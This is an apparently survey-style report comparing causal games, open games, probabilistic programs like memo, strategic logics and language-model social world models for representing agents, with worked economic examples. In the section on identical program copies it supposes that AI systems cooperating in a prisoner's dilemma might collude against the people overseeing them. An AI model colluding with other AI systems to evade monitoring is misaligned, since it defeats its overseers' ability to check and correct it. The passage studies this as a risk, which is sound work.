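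The only bridge variable is the amount she saves, a. We can solve the second period first. She has no reason to keep anything, so she spends all of 1.1a + 55, which gives her a utility of ln(1.1a + 55). That formula is all the first period needs to know about the second. If she spends c in the first period, then a = 140 − c, and she maximises

ln c + 0.9 × ln(1.1(140 − c) + 55)

The best choice is c = 100. She saves 40, which becomes 44, and spends 99 in the second period. If she expected to earn 165 in the second period instead of 55, she would like to spend about 153 in the first, but the constraint limits her to 140.

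This method works if the second model's decisions and observations d-separate the bridge from the second model's utilities. The best policy for the second model then doesn't depend on the policy used in the first. Benthall and Lujan call this condition *orthomodularity*.

They measure the efficiency gain by counting policies and report no running times. If the two parts have |π₁| and |π₂| possible policies and the bridge has |Y| possible values, the search falls from |π₁| × |π₂| combinations to about |π₂| × |Y| + |π₁|. With 1,000 policies in each part and 50 possible levels of saving, that is 51,000 instead of a million.

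A wider bridge can cancel the gain from splitting the model. In a variant of the example, the person gets used to what she spent in the first period and enjoys the same spending less in the second. The bridge then has to include past spending as well as savings. With 50 possible values for each, the bridge has 2,500 combinations, and the formula gives about 2.5 million, which is worse than not splitting the model. A solver can do better than the formula when the person sees the bridge, because it then only needs to compare her options at each value rather than whole policies.

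### Repeating the model, with memory inside it

Benthall and Lujan run an SCDM over time by linking each open input to a variable at the end of the period. The tank's closing level in one hour becomes its opening level in the next. These links and a discount variable turn the model into a *structural causal decision process* (SCDP), which needs only one diagram to represent a year of hourly steps.

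The discount can vary over time, since a person may be more patient in some years than in others. Economists use such differences to explain why wealth is so unequal. They would also affect hiring in the labour market. If workers valued the next year at 95% in patient years and 85% in impatient ones, firms in the mixed equilibrium would hire 1/6 of non-graduates in the patient years and 3/8 in the others.

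Memory is also part of the diagram. In a POMDP, the usual model of an agent that can't see everything, the agent's beliefs normally keep all the useful information from the past without reducing its utility. In an SCDP, an agent remembers something only if the modeller includes a variable for it. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, an agent chooses how accurately to remember its income history. The memory picks up random noise with standard deviation r in each period, and accuracy lowers the agent's utility by 1/r. Reducing r from 2 to 1/2 raises this loss from 1/2 to 2. They compare the agent to a firm that pays for cloud storage.

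However, their equation for solving a repeated model violates these limits because it maximizes over actions separately for every combination of starting state and random shocks. Taken literally, it would let the investor in their portfolio example choose between a safe asset and a risky one after learning how the risky one had performed, although she has to choose beforehand. Keeping the limits requires searching over decision rules that use only what the agent observes.

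That search is also harder to split into periods. Suppose an agent can store one yes-or-no note about its income. The note's later meaning depends on the rule the agent used to write it, just as the meaning of a degree depends on who studies. This makes the earlier rule relevant to the later decision, so orthomodularity fails. The models with the most realistic memory may therefore gain least from being split up.

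With these corrections, an SCDP could represent one manager and one tank for a year. But if the supplier also chooses the refill threshold, anticipating the manager's reaction, there are two agents, and Benthall and Lujan have so far defined only the single-agent case. They plan to extend their definitions to several agents and are developing a software library called scikit-agent.

### Why games are harder to join than decisions

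When one agent makes all the decisions, the second model can be replaced by a single number for each value of the bridge, the best expected utility the agent can get from there. With several agents, the second model may have more than one equilibrium, each with different expected utilities. Which equilibrium the agents play may even depend on what happened in the first model.

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma above once, and then each chooses A or B. They get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. On its own, the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both defect. But the joined game also has an equilibrium in which both cooperate and then choose A, and would choose B if either had defected. Cooperating gives each player 2 + 3 = 5, while defecting alone gives 3 + 1 = 4. The threat to choose B is credible because both choosing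 B is an equilibrium of the second game.

The first game's moves don't affect the second game's payoffs, so a modeller might leave them out of the bridge. The cooperative equilibrium would then disappear, as it would if a program solved the second game once and passed the same value back for every history. The bridge in a one-agent model has to contain everything that affects later payoffs or information about them, and in a game it also has to contain anything the agents might use to coordinate.

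### Games built to be joined

In *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), Ghani, Hedges and colleagues designed *open games* to deal with this problem. An open game takes in observations and sends out choices. It also receives payoffs from whatever follows it and can pass values back to whatever came before. Its best responses are defined relative to a *context*, which specifies what the players have observed and what payoff each possible choice would bring. The equilibria of a joined game are therefore computed from how each part would respond in the context created by the others, not from the equilibria each part has on its own.

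In one of their examples, a tyre-maker sets a price before car-makers decide how much to produce. Here we keep just one car-maker and add numbers. A tyre costs 1 to make, and the tyre-maker can charge 2 or 3 for it. The car-maker then orders either ten tyres or four. Before it pays for the tyres, it earns 35 from ten or 18 from four.

At the low price, the car-maker is left with 15 if it orders ten tyres and 10 if it orders four. At the high price, it is left with 5 if it orders ten and 6 if it orders four. So it orders ten at the low price and four at the high price. The tyre-maker's context is a profit of 10 for the low price and 8 for the high price, so it charges the low price. If we replace the car-maker with a customer who has to buy ten tyres at any price, the context changes to 10 and 20, and the tyre-maker charges the high price, even though its own part of the model hasn't changed.

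The original definition checks the car-maker's choice only at the price charged, so it also allows non-credible threats. If the car-maker plans to order four tyres at either price, the tyre-maker does best to charge 3, and four is then the car-maker's best order. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) requires subgame perfection in an example about two firms deciding whether to enter a market. It also allows players to randomise, which the original didn't. *Bayesian open games* (2019) adds chance events and private information.

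Frey, Hedges and colleagues (2021), in *Composing games into complex institutions*, use open games to compare ways of sharing irrigation water in Nepal. The basic block is one farmer's plot. Its inputs are a farmer, a water level and possibly a penalty, and its output is the remaining water. Three blocks in a row represent a village in which farmers upstream may leave too little for those downstream. Connecting a monitor's decision to the penalty inputs lets the monitor fine wasteful farmers. Frey and colleagues say this approach makes games easier to build and compare, but doesn't make them faster to solve or reduce the number of equilibria.

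Open games are much less useful for causal questions. We can imitate an announced intervention by replacing a block and solving the game again, and a secret one by replacing the block but keeping the old strategies. But Ghani and colleagues don't define interventions or counterfactuals, or give any counterpart to the graph tests for strategic relevance or incentives. *String diagrams for game theory* (2015) notes that open-game diagrams appear to be related to influence diagrams, which suggests that some of these tests could be adapted to open games.

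Joining two blocks also hides the variables between them unless the modeller copies them to the outside. Someone who receives the tyre-maker and car-maker as one block can't fix the price of tyres without opening the block. Ghani and colleagues treat a prisoner's dilemma as equal to a game in which one person picks the best of four options, because the strategies and best responses match. They regard this as a technical side effect that more elaborate mathematics avoids. Losing the distinction between the two games would be serious for an agent layer, since questions about manipulation depend on who controls what.

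### A changing number of agents

Each diagram in this report so far has a fixed list of agents, but real markets gain and lose firms, and the town in the labour-market example gains 100 workers a year.

The nearest precedent is the *probabilistic relational model*, which Hammond and colleagues mention only as related work. It is a template for Bayesian networks. It describes types of things, such as workers and firms, and relations between them, such as who applies where. Given a list of actual workers, firms and applications, a program builds a network in which each has its own copy of the variables for its type. All copies of a variable share one probability table, so the template stays the same size however many workers there are.

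A template for causal games would also need decisions and utilities for each type of agent. If all workers used the same decision rule, adding workers wouldn't add rules to solve for. But this would exclude equilibria in which identical agents behave differently. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they choose different lanes and 0 otherwise. If one always takes the left lane and the other the right, they get 1 each. With a shared rule, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which gives each 1/2 on average. The modeller could fix this by letting the drivers observe something that distinguishes them, such as who arrived first.

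Joining the diagram to a larger model is harder when the agents' own decisions determine how many agents there are. A firm enters a market if it expects a profit, which depends on how many others enter. We need to know which firms are in the market to build the network, but we have to solve the game to find out. One workaround is to include every firm that might enter and give each the option of staying out, with dummy values for the decisions it would have made after entering. Open games offer another, because a block can take the players as inputs. In Frey and colleagues' version, the outcome of one game can also determine which game comes next and who plays it. We still have to solve the resulting game, and Cavolowsky lists large groups of agents as an open challenge for learned models too.

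In a large population, counts of agents may be enough. One more applicant barely affects the labour market, so we never had to track individuals. The insurance market has only two firms, so a third would give customers another option and change the prices that both existing firms could charge. The modeller would have to solve that game again each time a firm entered or left, and every firm that foresaw this would factor it into its prices today.

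## What can causal games not express, and which other languages can?

Causal games have trouble with a changing number of agents. They also have trouble with people who make mistakes, change their aims, overlook options or move in an order that depends on earlier moves, and with AI systems that run copies of the same program.

### When the order of moves depends on earlier play

Suppose a worker can either apply to a firm or wait for the firm to call. Whoever makes contact names a wage first, and the other side hears it before naming its own. The firm's figure therefore depends on the worker's if the worker applies, and the reverse is true if the worker waits. A diagram with one node for each figure would need arrows in both directions, but a MAID can't contain a loop.

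The modeller can work around this by giving each side two nodes, one for an opening figure and one for a reply. Two of the four nodes then hold a dummy value in every play of the game. If any number of people can speak in any order, the diagram needs a node for each person at each position, so three people need 9 nodes and ten need 100. Interventions also become clumsier, because fixing the worker's figure at £15 an hour means fixing two nodes. The method that Hammond and colleagues use to turn a tree into a MAID requires this split, because it merges decision points into one variable only if the same variables come before all of them.

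Decision analysts faced the problem of asymmetry long before causal games existed. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes the usual remedy as symmetrizing, or padding the problem until every scenario has the same structure. Standard algorithms then spend time on options that aren't available. *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013) proposes a richer diagram in which a variable's possible values can depend on what has already happened. But *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) observes that many such extensions lose the simplicity that made influence diagrams attractive.

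A game tree can represent the wage talks without padding, using one branch in which the worker speaks first and another in which the firm does. But the modeller can ask fewer causal questions with a tree than with a causal game, because an intervention in a tree can depend only on earlier moves.

### Agents who make mistakes

All the forecasts for the hiring game assumed that workers and firms choose the best option. A rationality relation can also describe agents who settle for any rule whose average payoff is within some margin of the best. Suppose education is uninformative, so that half of all applicants are hard-working whatever the firm sees. Hiring then gives the firm 1/2 on average and rejecting gives it −1/2. A firm with a margin of 1 would settle for any rule, so its probability of hiring could be anything from 0 to 1.

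A *logit* rule gives a sharper prediction. It assumes that agents make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(hire) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ))

Here Δ is the expected advantage of hiring over rejecting, and λ is the firm's sensitivity to payoffs. In this example Δ = 1, and the firm hires with probability 0.5 when λ = 0, 0.73 when λ = 1, and 0.95 when λ = 3.

Mistakes by workers change what the firm can infer from a degree. Suppose workers also have a sensitivity of 1, and expect the firm to treat graduates and non-graduates alike. Studying can then only lower their payoff, but 27% of the hard-working and 12% of the lazy do it anyway. The lazy study less often because it lowers their payoff more. As a result, 69% of graduates are hard-working, which gives the firm a reason to favour graduates. Once workers foresee that, more of them study. At equilibrium, 60% of the hard-working and 35% of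 the lazy study, and the firm hires 85% of graduates and 57% of non-graduates. This is the only equilibrium at a sensitivity of 1. At a sensitivity of 5, there is again one equilibrium in which almost nobody studies and another in which almost everybody does.

So we can write a causal game for imperfect agents, but we can't solve it until someone supplies the formula and the sensitivity. The payoff table doesn't contain the sensitivity. If we double all the firm's payoffs, its best response stays the same, but a logit firm with a sensitivity of 1 hires 88% of the time instead of 73%. The modeller therefore has to estimate the sensitivity from behaviour, using the same payoff scale as the game.

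A rationality relation also describes only the rule an agent ends up with, not how the agent arrived at it. If a firm reads applications until it runs out of time, the modeller has to describe that procedure, and program code is a better language for that.

### Copies of the same program

Two AI systems run identical code and play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither sees the other's choice, but because their code is identical, they always make the same one. An ordinary causal game leaves out this constraint. It gives each system its own decision rule, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

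MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, distinguish two meanings of changing one system's rule. On the physical reading, someone changes what the program does on one machine, and the other machine is unaffected. The shared code is a common cause of both rules, but neither rule affects the other. On the logical reading, we change what the code does wherever it runs, so both rules change together.

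What a system does depends on how it reasons about this link.

- *Causal decision theory* uses the physical reading. If the other copy cooperates with probability c, cooperating gives 2c and defecting gives 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c. The system defects.
- *Evidential decision theory* treats the system's own choice as evidence about its copy. Cooperating suggests a payoff of 2 and defecting a payoff of 1, so the system cooperates.
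- *Functional decision theory* uses the logical reading and asks what the code should do everywhere. The comparison is again 2 against 1, and the system cooperates. In the terms of *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), it intervenes on a logical fact about its decision function, where a causal decision theorist would intervene on a physical fact about its behaviour.

Nobody has a theory of logical interventions yet. We can test a physical intervention by reprogramming some machines and leaving others alone, but MacDermott and colleagues concede that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation and experiment. They suggest that a version of evidential decision theory that evaluates whole decision rules is probably good enough, since it needs only data on which rules and outcomes occur together.

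We can imitate the copies in a causal game with a device from the work on forgetful agents. Fox and colleagues give their absent-minded driver one decision rule with arrows to both of her decisions. Each arrow stands for a separate random draw from that rule. A game tree does the same by putting both decision points in one information set, a case that *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also calls absentmindedness. If we treat the two machines as one agent that cooperates with probability q on each, the expected payoff per machine is

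2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q

and the best rule is always to cooperate. This works because the copies have the same payoffs. If one copy were buying something from the other, the modeller would have to decide whose payoff the shared rule should maximise.

Causal games have a related difficulty with predictors that have studied an agent's code. In *Newcomb's problem*, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. People who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, even though the contents are already fixed when they choose. MacDermott and colleagues represent this by drawing an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. In Hammond and colleagues'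 definition of a mechanised game, only decision rules can depend on other mechanisms, which rules out this arrow. The modeller has to turn the predictor into an agent that is rewarded for predicting correctly.

These cases matter for AI safety because developers can copy AI systems exactly and inspect their code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that several safety proposals rely on AI systems policing one another. Systems that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma might also collude against the people overseeing them, and an analyst who looked only for Nash equilibria would miss this risk.

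### Aims that change during play

The payoff formulas in a MAID are fixed, but people's aims change. Suppose a worker can take a job now, which is worth 5 to her, or go to university first. A degree would make the job worth 8, and studying would lower her payoff by 1. But half of all students come to like research and take a research post instead. That post is worth 1 by her present tastes and 8 by the tastes she would then have.

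If her present tastes count, university gives her (8 + 1)/2 − 1 = 3.5 on average, and she takes the job. If her later tastes count, university gives her 8 − 1 = 7, and she studies. A MAID gives the first answer only if the modeller treats her earlier and later selves as two agents with separate utilities. It gives the second if the modeller keeps one agent and adds a chance variable for her tastes, as with Jones and his robot mower.

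A causal game can represent an agent whose aims change, but awkwardly. If the agent makes ten decisions and could have any of three aims at each, splitting it into separate selves takes 30 decision nodes, 20 of which are idle in any one play. Program code is less cumbersome because each choice can have its own formula for what the agent wants at that moment. The modeller still has to decide which of the agent's aims an earlier choice should serve.

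### Options nobody has thought of

Suppose the firm in the hiring game has never thought of giving every applicant a trial week, which would reveal the applicant's temperament but reduce the firm's payoff by 1/2. With trials, it would hire only hard-working people and get 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 on average, twice what it gets by hiring everyone.

If the modeller leaves trials out of the diagram, the forecast is right until a rival advertises a trial week and a real firm copies the idea. The subjective games used for mistaken beliefs can start the firm in a game without trials. But a firm that has never thought of trials gives zero probability to every game that contains them, and evidence can't raise a probability from zero. A causal game can therefore represent the firm before and after the discovery, but it can't derive the discovery from the firm's own reasoning.

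The modeller can script the change so that the option appears once the rival's advertisement does, but this works only for options the modeller has thought of. The insurance model had the same weakness. A language model is more useful because it can suggest ways to screen applicants that nobody has listed, though the list may still be incomplete.

### Programs in which agents reason about agents

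A probabilistic program is code in which some lines make random choices and others take account of observations. Software then computes the probabilities of the results. WebPPL is one language for writing these programs. Since code can contain other code, a program can represent Alice working out what Bob thinks. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (2018) applied this idea to agents that act over time.

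*A Domain Specific PPL for Reasoning about Reasoning* (2025) identifies two obstacles. Thinking about thinking confuses programmers, and the programs run extremely slowly. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, tackle both with a language called memo, whose basic statements say what an agent thinks, chooses or observes. This is a sketch of the hiring game in that style:

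```
firm: thinks[
  worker: chooses(t in Temperaments, wpp=1),
  worker: chooses(e in Educations, wpp=exp(5 * offer(e) - cost(t, e)))
]
firm: observes worker.e is {Degree}
firm: chooses(j in Decisions, wpp=exp(E[profit(worker.t, j)]))
return Pr[ firm.j == {Hire} ]
```

"wpp" means "with probability proportional to". The first block is the firm's model of the worker, who is equally likely to have either temperament and chooses an education by the logit rule. The function offer(e) is the worker's guess at the chance of getting a job with education e. The firm then sees a degree, updates its view of the worker's temperament, and makes its own choice by the same rule.

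If the worker guesses that the chance of a job is the same with or without a degree, the firm hires a graduate with probability 0.90 and a non-graduate with probability 0.67. To model a worker who thinks harder about the firm, we replace that guess with another "thinks" block. This extra level of reasoning lowers the probability of hiring a graduate to 0.87, and further levels bring it to the equilibrium value of 0.85.

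The program also makes it easy to separate secret changes from announced ones. If someone secretly forces a worker to study, the firm's model of workers stays the same and it hires with probability 0.90. If the state announces that everyone must study, we change the firm's model too, and the probability falls to 0.73. It is harder to work out what would have happened to one applicant, because the modeller must specify how the firm randomises, as in a causal game.

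Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, show how easily such a model goes wrong in a more general language. Zoe wants to meet Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. To put numbers on their example, suppose there are two bars, Ali goes to the nearer one 70% of the time, and meeting him is worth 10 to Zoe. Her best plan is to go to the nearer bar, where she has a 70% chance of meeting him. The obvious WebPPL program puts their chance of meeting above 99.9%. It weights each combination of bars by how much Zoe would like it, which favors the combinations in which they meet. This makes her choice depend on his, even though she doesn't know where he will go.

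The memo compiler rejects the equivalent program because Zoe's formula uses a fact she doesn't know. The programmer has to write Zoe's expected utility instead. Chandra and colleagues note that even experienced programmers often make this type of mistake in general-purpose probabilistic languages.

They also argue that a single Bayesian network can't represent one person's inference about another's inference. This is less of a problem for a MAID, because solving the game produces each agent's decision rule and any inference the rule requires, such as the firm's inference about a worker's temperament from their degree. The objection is stronger when beliefs are wrong, since an ordinary MAID can't represent Zoe's mistaken view of Ali.

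According to the developers' page for *memo lang*, some projects have shrunk to a third of their former length or less, and some models run at least 3,000 times faster. The developers can write a solver for POMDPs (step-by-step decision problems with hidden information) in 15 lines. A program with nested beliefs still lacks the single graph that the incentive tests need, so one has to change the program and rerun it for each case to find out what an agent would gain by influencing something.

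### Logics of what agents can bring about

Logics of strategic ability are useful when we don't know what agents want but need to know what they could do, such as whether a group can guarantee an outcome whatever everyone else does. They use a *concurrent game structure*, which describes the possible states and needs no utilities. In each state, every agent picks a move, and the combination of moves determines the next state.

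Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, build one of these structures from a structural causal model. In their example, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, a detector sends a signal, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The driver and the detector act first and the assistant acts second, so with two options each, the structure has 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states.

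Their main result connects two ideas of responsibility, having caused an outcome and having been able to prevent it. They prove that a group's choices are a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. The detector and the assistant are each a cause of the car's staying safe, because switching off either one would have led to a collision. The condition about everyone else matters because the driver or the assistant can guarantee safety alone by braking, but the detector can do so only if the assistant responds to its signal.

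In the hiring game, such a logic correctly implies that no worker can guarantee getting a job, since the firm can always refuse. It is less reliable about the firm, because Kerkhove and colleagues build a separate structure for each setting of the background variables, which include the worker's temperament. In a structure where the worker is hard-working, the firm can hire them, and in one where the worker is lazy, it can reject them. The firm therefore seems able to make the right decision every time, but a real firm doesn't know which structure it is in.

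The structures also grow as fast as game trees. If twenty agents each make one yes-or-no choice in turn, there are about two million states. Knowing that a firm could reject everyone also doesn't help us predict whether it will. Kerkhove and colleagues say utilities could be added to study rational behaviour, as Hammond and colleagues do, but they don't pursue this. Leaving utilities out is an advantage in safety work, because a proof that no group of components can cause a collision still holds if we are wrong about the components' goals.

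### Social world models filled in by language models

To use these languages, someone has to write down who the agents are, what they have seen and what they believe. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. For each step of a story, the model fills in a form recording the state of the surroundings and what each person observes, thinks and does. The same model or another one then answers questions using the story and the form. The model that fills in the form isn't given the questions.

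Zhou and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on five benchmarks about people's beliefs and goals. The form improved 24 of the 25 results compared with step-by-step reasoning alone. On FANToM, which tests who knows what in a conversation that people join and leave, OpenAI's o1 got every question about a conversation right 62% of the time, up from 42%. On ParaToMi, which asks where people think an object is, o1's accuracy rose from 84% to 93%. Current models are much stronger and may gain less from the form.

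Filling in the form and reasoning from it were separate skills. The smaller o3-mini was no better than o1 at ParaToMi, but its forms raised o1's accuracy to 94%. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 of o1's mistakes and traced about 80% of them to the form. In one story, Evelyn puts a persimmon in a basket, Amelia leaves, and Evelyn moves the persimmon to a bucket. The form wrongly recorded that Amelia had seen the move. In a causal game, the same mistake would be a single wrong information link.

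The forms can also help an agent decide what to do. Before acting, the agent uses a model to predict how the situation would change, then revises its plan. Zhou and colleagues tried this in SOTOPIA, a set of role-plays in which each character has a private goal and is scored from 0 to 10 on achieving it. Scores rose by up to 18%, with larger gains when the characters' goals conflicted. Some pairings of agent and predictive model did worse, however. For example, Llama 4 scored lower with o1's predictions than with none.

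The form separates what is true from what each person has observed, so a user can describe a secret change by altering only what is true. But a language model then writes the forecast, which doesn't have to be consistent with the form, the agents' stated aims or the model's own answer to a similar question. Each step also requires more model calls, and Zhou and colleagues warn that errors about private beliefs or unspoken norms can carry over into later steps.

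A robot can also learn a model of this kind without text. *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* (Alcedo, Lima and Alami, 2025) describes a simulated robot that follows a person to an unknown destination. The robot learns to summarise its surroundings in eight variables with eight values each. To estimate what the person believes, it predicts what it would see if it moved to the person's position. This method assumes that the person has similar senses, and it doesn't cover what the person thinks about the robot's beliefs. The variables are discrete, as in a symbolic model, but they have no names, so a reader can't easily check what they mean.

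### The case for a language that can say less

| | Readability | Causal questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal game | one diagram, with tables or formulas | interventions, counterfactuals and incentives | finding the equilibria |
| Game tree | clear for small games, but dependencies are hard to see | some interventions, and counterfactuals with extra care | size, which can double with each yes-or-no variable |
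| memo program | short, but the reader has to know the language | secret and announced changes, with no graph test for incentives | more computation for each level of reasoning |
| Strategic logic | formulas for specialists | who caused or could have prevented an outcome | number of states |
| Social world model | ordinary language | any question, with no guarantee that the answers are consistent | calls to a language model at every step |

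A modeller who wants to express as much as possible would choose a general-purpose programming language, which can imitate all the others. Chandra and colleagues give the best argument against this choice. They hold that a language captures a theory of how minds work through the models it rules out. For example, WebPPL can express everything memo can, but it also runs programs that memo rules out, in which an agent knows things it has no way of finding out.

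The same defence applies to causal games. If there is no information link from Ali's choice to Zoe's, no decision rule for Zoe can depend on where Ali went, so the modeller can't make her clairvoyant by accident. A reviewer can check that the arrow is missing without reading any formulas. Fox and colleagues note that software can test whether one decision rule is relevant to another in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. No such general test exists for unrestricted code, where it may be impossible to tell in advance whether a program will finish.

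Restrictions also make it easier to learn a model from data. The hiring game has five variables. If we know their order, there are ten possible arrows and therefore 1,024 possible graphs, few enough for a computer to compare each one with the data. But infinitely many programs could produce the same data, and many of them would contain an agent who knows something it had no way of finding out.
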